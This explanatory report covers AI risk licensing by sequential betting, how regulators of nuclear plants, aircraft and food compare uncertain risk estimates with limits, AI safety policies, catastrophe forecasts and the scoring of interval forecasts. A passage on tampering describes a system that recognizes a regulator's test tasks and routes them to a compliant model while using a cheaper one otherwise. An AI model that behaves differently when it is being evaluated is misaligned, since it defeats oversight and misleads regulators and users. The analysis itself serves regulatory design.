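Such a license can grow or shrink task by task, as if the vendor were betting on its own agent. *Multi-Armed Sequential Hypothesis Testing by Betting* (2026) traces this kind of testing to the statisticians Abraham Wald and Herbert Robbins. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) sets out the rules. The bettor starts with a wealth of 1 and, before each observation, announces the multiplier that will apply to its wealth under each possible result. The multiplier must average no more than 1 under every distribution in the set being tested, here the banned set.

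Singh and colleagues derive the best license for a cautious vendor, meaning one who wants the logarithm of its earnings to be as high as possible on average. After *n* tasks with results *z*₁, …, *z*ₙ, it pays

*C* × [Q(*z*₁)/P\*(*z*₁)] × … × [Q(*z*ₙ)/P\*(*z*ₙ)], up to a maximum of *R*.

Q is the vendor's own distribution, and P\* is, roughly, the banned distribution that is hardest to tell apart from it.

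Suppose a vendor believes its agent's harm rate is 0.0002. The closest banned rate is 0.001. Each harmless task multiplies the license by 0.9998/0.999, a gain of about 0.08%, and each harmful one multiplies it by 0.0002/0.001, or 0.2. The vendor therefore risks losing 80% of its license on every task. With a fee of 1 and a cap of 20, one possible run looks like this.

| Tasks so far | What has happened | Value of the license |
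|---|---|---|
| 0 | The vendor has paid the fee | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | No harm | 2.2 |
| 2,000 | No harm | 5.0 |
| 2,001 | First harmful action | 0.99 |
| about 5,750 | No further harm | 20 |

Without the harmful action, the license would have reached the cap after 3,743 tasks. A vendor willing to take more risk could bet everything on each task being harmless. It would then reach the cap after 2,995 harmless tasks, the same number as in the fixed test, but a single harmful action would leave it with nothing.

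A banned agent has at most a 5% chance of reaching 20, however often anyone checks the running total. The harm bound in the previous section relied on the same fact about positive quantities that never rise on average. *Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions* (2026) gives the version for a single check at the end, and a result by the mathematician Jean Ville covers repeated checks. Testers who use bets can therefore stop early or continue after a bad start without the error described earlier, which comes from extending a fixed test.

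### Three experiments

Singh and colleagues first tried their theory on three possible outcomes and three banned distributions, (0.35, 0.35, 0.30), (0.35, 0.30, 0.35) and (0.30, 0.35, 0.35). A simulated vendor drew from each a third of the time, which made all three outcomes equally likely. One regulator tested the vendor against each banned distribution separately and granted it a license, because the mixture matches none of them. A second regulator also tested against every mixture of the three, and the vendor did not participate.

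The vendor's mixture is close to every banned distribution. Evidence against the nearest ones grows by only about 0.26% per draw, so a license that requires twentyfold evidence would take over 1,000 draws. The result illustrates the theorem but doesn't show that the vendor cheated, because the first regulator's rule banned three distributions and the mixture was not one of them.

The second experiment used Waterbirds, a set of pictures in which waterbirds usually appear on water and landbirds on land. Of the 4,795 training pictures, only 56 show a waterbird on land and 184 a landbird on water. A model with ordinary training often relies on the background to identify the bird. A second model's training emphasized whichever group it was doing worst on, which makes it rely less on the background. The regulator banned the first model's behavior and every mixture of it with random guessing.

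The fee was 15 and the cap 250. After 300 pictures used for calibration, the second model's license grew to the cap, while the first model's never recovered the fee. Nearly all of the difference came from birds on the "wrong" background. The license can therefore separate two real models, but the regulator had built the banned set from the model it wanted to exclude, so another model that relied on backgrounds differently might lie outside that set and earn a license.

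The third experiment used a fairness requirement that the rates of positive predictions for two groups differ by less than 0.6. The regulator let vendors bet on pairs of predictions, one from each group, rather than writing out the banned set. Vendors lost money when the two predictions differed and gained money when they matched.

The paper's account is inconsistent. It gives the simulated gaps as 0.4 and 0.6 in one place and 0.3 and 0.6 in another. It also mentions a vendor with a gap of 0.5 that stayed out, even though it complied with the threshold of 0.6. Singh and colleagues explain that the share of pairs that differ can exceed the gap between the groups, so the license may exclude some vendors just inside the limit.

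One can check this from the prediction rates they used, 0.1 for one group and 0.1 plus the gap for the other. If the two predictions in a pair are independent, they differ with probability 0.18 + 0.8 × gap. This reaches 0.6 at a gap of 0.525, so the license enforces a limit of 0.525 and wrongly excludes vendors with gaps between 0.525 and 0.6. A vendor with a gap of 0.5 could still profit, but even with the best stake, its license would typically take over 800 pairs to double, compared with about 34 at a gap of 0.4. Growth that slow would not be visible in a short simulation.

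### What the scheme takes for granted

Singh and colleagues say that the scheme works through incentives and assumes that vendors act rationally. It does not physically stop a bad vendor from selling, and an overconfident vendor may pay the fee anyway. The regulator still has some protection because a banned agent rarely reaches the cap, but the regulator would need another rule to keep vendors with small licenses out of the market.

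The cap must also cover everything a vendor gains from approval. Suppose the fee is 1, the cap is 20 and the false-pass rate is 5%, so a bad vendor just breaks even. If approval also impresses investors, and the vendor values that at 10, it expects to earn 0.05 × 30 = 1.5 for a fee of 1 and will apply. To deter it, the regulator would have to cut the false-pass rate to one in 30 or raise the fee.

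Good vendors need to know their own harm rates accurately. In the example of the bets, suppose the vendor believed that its harm rate was 0.0002 when it was really 0.0005. Its agent would comply easily, but a typical license would hardly grow, because the rare losses of 80% would cancel the steady gains. If the vendor knew the true rate, it would stake about half of its license each time and could expect to reach the cap after roughly 19,500 tasks. To find out the true rate, the vendor would have to run thousands of tests before applying.

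The evidence has to come from the same mix of tasks as real use. Otherwise, the agent in the first section could legitimately earn a license in an office with few traps and then break the limit in one with many. Drawing the evidence from each customer's own tasks would solve this, but it would require more testing and reduce customers' privacy.

Tampering is harder to deal with. The theory allows for systems that send different requests to different models, and treats the system's output as the vendor's distribution. If such a system can recognize the regulator's tasks, it can send them to a compliant model and everything else to a cheaper one. A vendor could also behave well until its license reached the cap and then replace the model. Licenses that expire and start again from the fee would limit this kind of replacement, but only evidence from ordinary use, which the vendor can't identify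 or edit, would prevent the selective routing.

The regulator may have incentives of its own. *Avoiding the Tragedy of the Commons in AI Regulation via Dynamic Licensing* warns that market pressure could lead regulators who provide oversight as a service into a race to the bottom. In the terms used here, a regulator who wanted more customers could lower its fee without tightening its test. If the fee fell from 5% of the cap to 2% while the false-pass rate stayed at 5%, a vendor at the limit would expect to earn two and a half times what it paid.

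## How should policy thresholds treat a range of risk estimates?

A regulator that limits a risk has to decide which estimate of it to compare with the limit. Analysts who are unsure of a risk can report its mean, a chosen percentile or the upper end of a range, and these can fall on opposite sides of the limit. Agencies for nuclear power, aircraft and food have each settled on a practice for this comparison. Most AI rules don't yet require this choice, because they state acceptable risk without probabilities.

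### The mean, a percentile or the upper end

Suppose analysts describe their uncertainty about the office agent's harm rate with a lognormal distribution, which has a long tail of high values. The median is 0.0002, and there is a 5% chance that the rate is more than ten times that.

| Number compared with the limit of 0.001 | Value | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.0002 | Accept |
| Mean | 0.0005 | Accept |
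| 95th percentile | 0.002 | Reject |

Greater uncertainty can raise the mean even when the median stays the same. If the 95th percentile were 100 times the median of 0.0002, instead of ten times, the mean would rise to about 0.01, which is ten times the limit. A regulator who cares only about expected losses should use the mean. A percentile makes more sense when a high rate would do disproportionate damage, such as when every copy of a model shares the same flaw.

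If the analysts can't agree on one distribution, each distribution in their credal set has its own mean and 95th percentile. Whoever sets a threshold then has to decide which number to take from each distribution and what to do when those numbers differ.

### Nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) compares mean risk estimates with its thresholds. Its Regulatory Guide 1.174 applies when a nuclear plant's operator wants to change something that the plant's license covers. The main measure is core damage frequency, the expected number of core-damaging accidents per reactor-year.

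| Increase in core damage frequency | How the NRC treats the request |
|---|---|
| Below one in a million | Considers it, usually without a figure for the plant's total |
| One in a million to one in 100,000 | Considers it only if the total is below one in 10,000 |
| Above one in 100,000 | Does not normally consider it |

The mean covers uncertainty about the calculation's inputs, such as how often a pump fails. It doesn't fully cover uncertainty about whether the calculation has the right structure. For that, the operator has to look for reasonable alternative assumptions that would make the result worse, then show that the change would still meet the guidelines or explain why those assumptions don't apply. In effect, the NRC takes the mean within each model and looks at the highest mean across a small set of models. This is close to an upper prevision, although the guide doesn't use the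 term.

The NRC describes the lines between its regions as "intentionally blurry", and its staff review a request more closely as the figures approach a line. This makes sense when the figures are rough, but it requires a regulator to review the requests. Where operators approve their own changes, the guide allows no leeway for changes that exceed the guidelines. AI developers mostly approve their own releases, so the stricter version is the better model for them.

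### Aircraft and food

The US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance *AC 25.1309-1B* also sets its aviation targets as averages, per flight hour. The probability should be on the order of one in 100,000 or less for failures that would significantly reduce safety margins, one in 10 million or less for hazardous failures, and one in a billion or less for catastrophic failures. The guidance states the first two targets as ranges, but a probability below the range also complies, so the targets are upper limits.

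The phrase "on the order of" allows some slack, so a calculated probability of three in a billion could still be acceptable for a catastrophic failure. But component failure data are seldom precise, and applicants have to allow for that conservatively when they estimate the probability. The final figure alone doesn't show whether the caution in the estimate is larger than the leniency in the comparison.

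The FAA combines numerical limits with other rules. With narrow exceptions, it prohibits designs in which a single failure could lead to a catastrophe, however improbable that failure is. It also doesn't let applicants make a risk that arises only during landing look smaller by averaging it over the whole flight. A similar rule would require the office agent to meet its limit on tasks that contain traps, not just on average across all tasks.

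The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) mainly advises and leaves others to set the threshold. Under EFSA's *Reporting uncertainty analysis*, scientists may express a conclusion's uncertainty as a probability, a full distribution, probability bounds or a range from a standard scale. They must also describe any uncertainty they couldn't quantify and state exactly what the probability refers to.

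Suppose such a panel reported that it was 80% to 97% certain that the office agent's harm rate was below 0.001. If the company requires 95% certainty and interprets the range cautiously, it rejects the agent because the lower bound is only 80%. If it requires 75%, the agent passes. Probability bounds give decision-makers an honest account of the evidence, but someone still has to choose the required level and which end of the range must meet it.

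### Acceptable risk in AI rules

The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) covers general-purpose AI models that could cause large-scale harm. Companies that sign it agree to estimate the probability and severity of each such harm, but the estimate may be a word such as "moderate". One of the Code's examples gives a percentage range for probability and a range in euros for damage.

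Signatories also have to sort risks into measurable tiers based on what a model can do, and explain how they use the tiers to decide what is acceptable. The Code sets no maximum probability. According to the US research center CSET, companies choose how much risk to accept, but they have to do so in advance so that they can't adjust the level just before a release.

The Code's nearest equivalent to an upper-end rule is its safety margin, which has to allow for uncertainty in the risk assessment, later improvements in the model and safeguards that might fail. The Code doesn't say how large the margin should be, and a fixed one would be a poor substitute for a range. Suppose a company with a limit of 0.001 accepts any agent whose estimated harm rate is at most half that. An agent with one harmful action in 2,000 tasks and an agent with 50 in 100,000 would both pass, but the first has an upper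 95% confidence bound of about 0.0024, well over the limit, while the second's is about 0.0006. A company could avoid this by defining its margin as the distance from the best estimate to the upper bound, which grows when there is less evidence.

Other thresholds rarely include probabilities either. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) draw on a workshop with 22 experts and find that existing thresholds mostly describe capabilities or use phrases such as "meaningful uplift". They cite California's SB 53, which defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage but sets no numerical limit on its probability. AIGI (2025), a research group at Oxford, suggests that tiers could instead reflect the harm a system is expected to cause. Such tiers would depend on the mean harm, and calculating it would require the probabilities that current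 tiers leave out.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) lists five US companies' frameworks for managing such risks. The OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta frameworks set their thresholds by what a model could enable people to do. xAI's August 2025 framework came closer to a probability limit, accepting a model for release if it answered fewer than one in 20 of the restricted queries in a test. But that limit applied to the test score and made no allowance for sampling error. A model that answered four of 100 such queries would pass, although its true rate could plausibly be as high as 9%.

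### A threshold met in advance

Anthropic's policy has changed the most. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version listed the safeguards needed at each capability level to keep catastrophic risk "at an acceptable level", and Anthropic committed to pausing if it couldn't put them in place. A substantially different version followed in February 2026. The version in force since July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has a large section on Risk Reports, including when outsiders review them.

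One of the policy's thresholds concerns AI-assisted research that doubles the pace at which AI improves. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes a stock-market filing of November 10, 2026, in which Anthropic determined that it had met this threshold. It based this on the models and the rate of progress it expected, not on what it had observed in current models. The day before, Anthropic had published an assessment that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the assessment covers a single model while the filing concerns where the company's research is heading.

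The threshold is a speed rather than a probability of harm, and the determination that Zinner quotes includes no range. But it shows how much depends on which end of a range triggers a rule. Suppose the estimated speed-up were between 1.5 and 2.5 times. A company that waited for the lower end to reach 2 would not yet have acted, while one that waited only for the upper end to reach 2 would have. Anthropic's decision to go by expected progress is closer to the second approach. The EU Code similarly requires companies to act if they can reasonably foresee that a risk will soon be unacceptable.

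### Do the catastrophe forecasts describe the same event?

Forecasts of catastrophe are the hardest case for any threshold, because they vary widely and there are no past cases to check them against. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) contrasts the forecasts of experts in its survey with that of Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. The experts put the probability of a catastrophe caused by AI at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050, while Amodei has given a figure of 25%.

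These forecasts cover different events. The expert survey described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* defines a catastrophe as more than a tenth of the world's population dying within five years. The institute presents Amodei's figure as the chance of human extinction in the next few decades. But Axios, which it cites, reported in September 2025 that Amodei saw a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which could include outcomes that kill far fewer people, such as a permanent dictatorship. If Amodei did mean extinction, the disagreement would be wider than it looks, because anyone who gives extinction a 25% chance should consider the deaths of a tenth of humanity at least as likely.

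Two other sets of forecasts show how much the definition matters. The institute now collects forecasts from four leading AI models, using almost the same definition as its expert survey. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of 272 experts in late 2025, used a much lower threshold for a catastrophe and asked about 24 risks separately.

| Who | Event | By | Probability |
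|---|---|---|---|
| Surveyed experts (median) | AI catastrophe that kills over 10% of people | 2050 | 2% |
| Four AI models (median) | AI catastrophe that kills at least 10% of people | 2050 | 6% |
| Surveyed experts (median) | AI event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 2050 | 62% |
| 272 experts | For example, over 1 million deaths or $100 billion in losses | 2030 | Over 10% for 18 of the 24 risks |
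| Amodei | Things go "really, really badly" | Not stated | 25% |

Only the first two rows are similar enough to compare. A single range covering all five, from 2% to 62%, would mostly reflect differences between the questions.

### Is a spread of opinions a credal set?

A regulator could build a credal set from forecasts of the same event by taking each forecaster's probability and every weighted average of them. Levi's argument for keeping disagreements visible instead of averaging them into one number applies here. But a credal set is supposed to contain the probabilities that the evidence leaves open, and a panel's opinions may be a poor guide to those. The panel may include someone whose view the evidence has already refuted, or leave out a view that the evidence allows but no member holds. Adding forecasters can never narrow the range, even though new evidence usually should.

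The published medians also don't show most of the spread. At least half of the surveyed experts must have given 2% or more for 2050. Suppose nine of ten forecasters say 2% and the tenth says 25%. The median is 2%, the mean is 4.3% and the highest estimate is 25%. A regulator who followed the NRC's practice would need at least the mean, and couldn't calculate it from the median.

Suppose a government set a limit of 5% on the chance of such a catastrophe by 2050. The experts' median would meet this limit, but the four AI models' forecasts range from 1.5% to 7.5%, so they would exceed it under the upper-end rule. If the limit were 1%, even the lowest of the four forecasts would exceed it. The disagreement therefore matters much more when the limit is lenient than when it is strict.

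It is less clear what the government should do when the forecasts exceed the limit, because they cover all AI development worldwide and no single company could bring them down to 1% by withholding a model. The NRC avoids this problem by looking mainly at how much a proposed change would add to the risk, and it considers the total only when the addition is large enough. The expert survey allows a similar comparison because it asked for forecasts under different rates of progress. The median for 2050 was 1% if AI progressed slowly and 5% if rapidly. Subtracting medians is a rough method, but the difference of about four percentage points is a better estimate than the total of how much a policy on the speed of development could change the risk. Estimating the effect of one release would be much harder.

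### When the model of the risk is incomplete

Analysts can list the ways a catastrophe could happen and estimate each step, instead of estimating its probability directly. Jackson and colleagues describe one such method, which combines expert estimates in a simulation to produce ranges for annual damage. They note that thresholds may require upper-bound estimates, whereas many current methods in effect produce lower bounds because they cover only some possible scenarios.

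The upper end of a risk range can be too low if the analysis leaves out some sources of risk. Suppose analysts study four kinds of cyberattack and conclude that the chance of a disaster from them is between 0.1% and 0.4% a year. The 0.4% is an upper bound only for those four kinds. More data on them would narrow the range and make it look more trustworthy, but the range still wouldn't include the risk from a fifth kind. The NRC calls this completeness uncertainty. It suggests remedies such as widening the analysis, setting a stricter limit, or changing the proposal so that the missing part is irrelevant. An AI developer could change its proposal in this way by withholding the features its analysts haven't studied.

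Most current risk models also assume that the steps of an attack are independent, which Jackson and colleagues consider rarely justified. An AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. Suppose an attack has three steps, and the chance of success at each is either 10% or 50%, with equal probability. If the steps vary independently, the attack succeeds 2.7% of the time on average. If all three depend on the same underlying ability, it succeeds 6.3% of the time. The estimate would exceed a 5% threshold only in the second case.

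The workshop favored using several models of the same risk instead of one. Jackson and colleagues suggest averaging the results, as weather forecasters do, while treating any differences between them as useful information. Weather forecasters can weight their models by past accuracy because they find out every day which were right. Nobody can do that for catastrophes, so for a safety threshold it seems better to report the range across models than an average whose weights are guesses. The range matters less for choosing between precautions. If two models give different estimates of the total damage but the same precaution reduces it most in both, that precaution is still the best choice.

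### Pushing up the upper end

One objection to an upper-end rule is that somebody can always propose a worse possibility, so a single forecaster who says 90% would set policy for everyone. An opponent of a project could recruit such a forecaster, just as a vendor could recruit an optimist if the rule used the lower end.

The NRC counts an alternative assumption only if it is broadly accepted among specialists and has a technical basis at least as sound as that of the assumption it would replace. The search for alternatives need not be exhaustive. This works for reactors, where engineers share test data and operating experience. Specialists agree much less about AI catastrophes, so a strict test of acceptance might exclude every model, including the optimistic ones.

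A regulator could instead publish the rules for setting the range before collecting any forecasts. It might drop the highest and lowest tenth of the forecasts, or require each forecaster to support their forecast with a chain of events that others can examine. Dropping the top tenth protects against someone recruited to give an extreme forecast, but it would also discard the forecast of a lone forecaster who had noticed a real danger. Requiring reasons is probably better, though it takes more work and somebody has to judge them.

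### Wide ranges as an excuse

The opposite worry is that a company will point to a range of 1% to 25% and argue that nobody knows enough to justify doing anything. This argument works only if the default rule lets the company continue until the lower end of the range exceeds the limit. A company can also use a single number as an excuse, by quoting whichever median it likes best.

Some decisions are easy even when the range of risk estimates is wide. Suppose a catastrophe would cost 10,000 units, and a precaution that costs 5 units would cut its probability by a tenth. The precaution reduces the expected loss by 10 units if the probability is 1%, and by 50 units if it is 5%. It is worth taking at either end, so a company can't cite the range as a reason to wait. The range matters only for precautions that are worth their cost at one end but not the other, such as one that has the same effect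 but costs 30 units.

### Scoring interval forecasts

Regulators who rely on forecasters need a way to reward accuracy. For single probabilities, a standard method is the Brier score. A forecaster who reports *f* gets a penalty of (1 − *f*)² if the event happens and *f*² if it doesn't. Forecasters minimize their expected penalty only by reporting the probability they believe. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper.

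This incentive to report honestly fails when forecasters can also report intervals. Suppose a regulator accepts the report "0.2 to 0.5", with a penalty of 0.49 if the event happens and 0.16 if it doesn't. A forecaster would always do better to report 0.35, which has penalties of about 0.42 and 0.12. But if the regulator reduces the interval's penalties to 0.36 and 0.09, a forecaster who believes the probability is exactly 0.35 expects a penalty of about 0.18 for reporting the interval and 0.23 for reporting 0.35, and so has a reason to misreport. The regulator can avoid both problems only by giving the interval the same penalties as some single number, and then forecasters have no reason to prefer one to the other.

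Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2012), in *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities*, proved the general result that no single-number score is strictly proper for interval forecasts. They also found a partial solution, a two-part score in which the second part only breaks ties. This score gives forecasters who choose by Γ-maximin or Levi's two-step rule an incentive to report honestly.

Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025) take another approach in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*. The decision-maker first tells forecasters which methods it might use to combine their set of probabilities into one, such as averaging or taking the worst case. It then picks one of these methods at random and scores the resulting probability. If the random choice is suitably designed, forecasters do best by reporting their whole set honestly. This assumes that they care only about their score. A forecaster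 who wants a project stopped, and knows that the regulator may use the worst case, has a reason to exaggerate unless the reward for scoring well is large enough to outweigh it.

Forecasts of rare events are hard to score even when they are single numbers. Ruling out a probability of 2% with 95% confidence would take about 149 independent cases in which the event didn't happen, and there will never be that many for a global catastrophe. Regulators can score forecasters on related questions that have answers sooner. In the institute's survey, experts also forecast the cybercrime losses that the FBI would report for 2026. Their median was $25 billion if AI progressed slowly and $31 billion if it progressed rapidly. Those forecasts can be checked within a year or so, although accuracy on cybercrime losses is only weak evidence that someone can forecast extinction risk.
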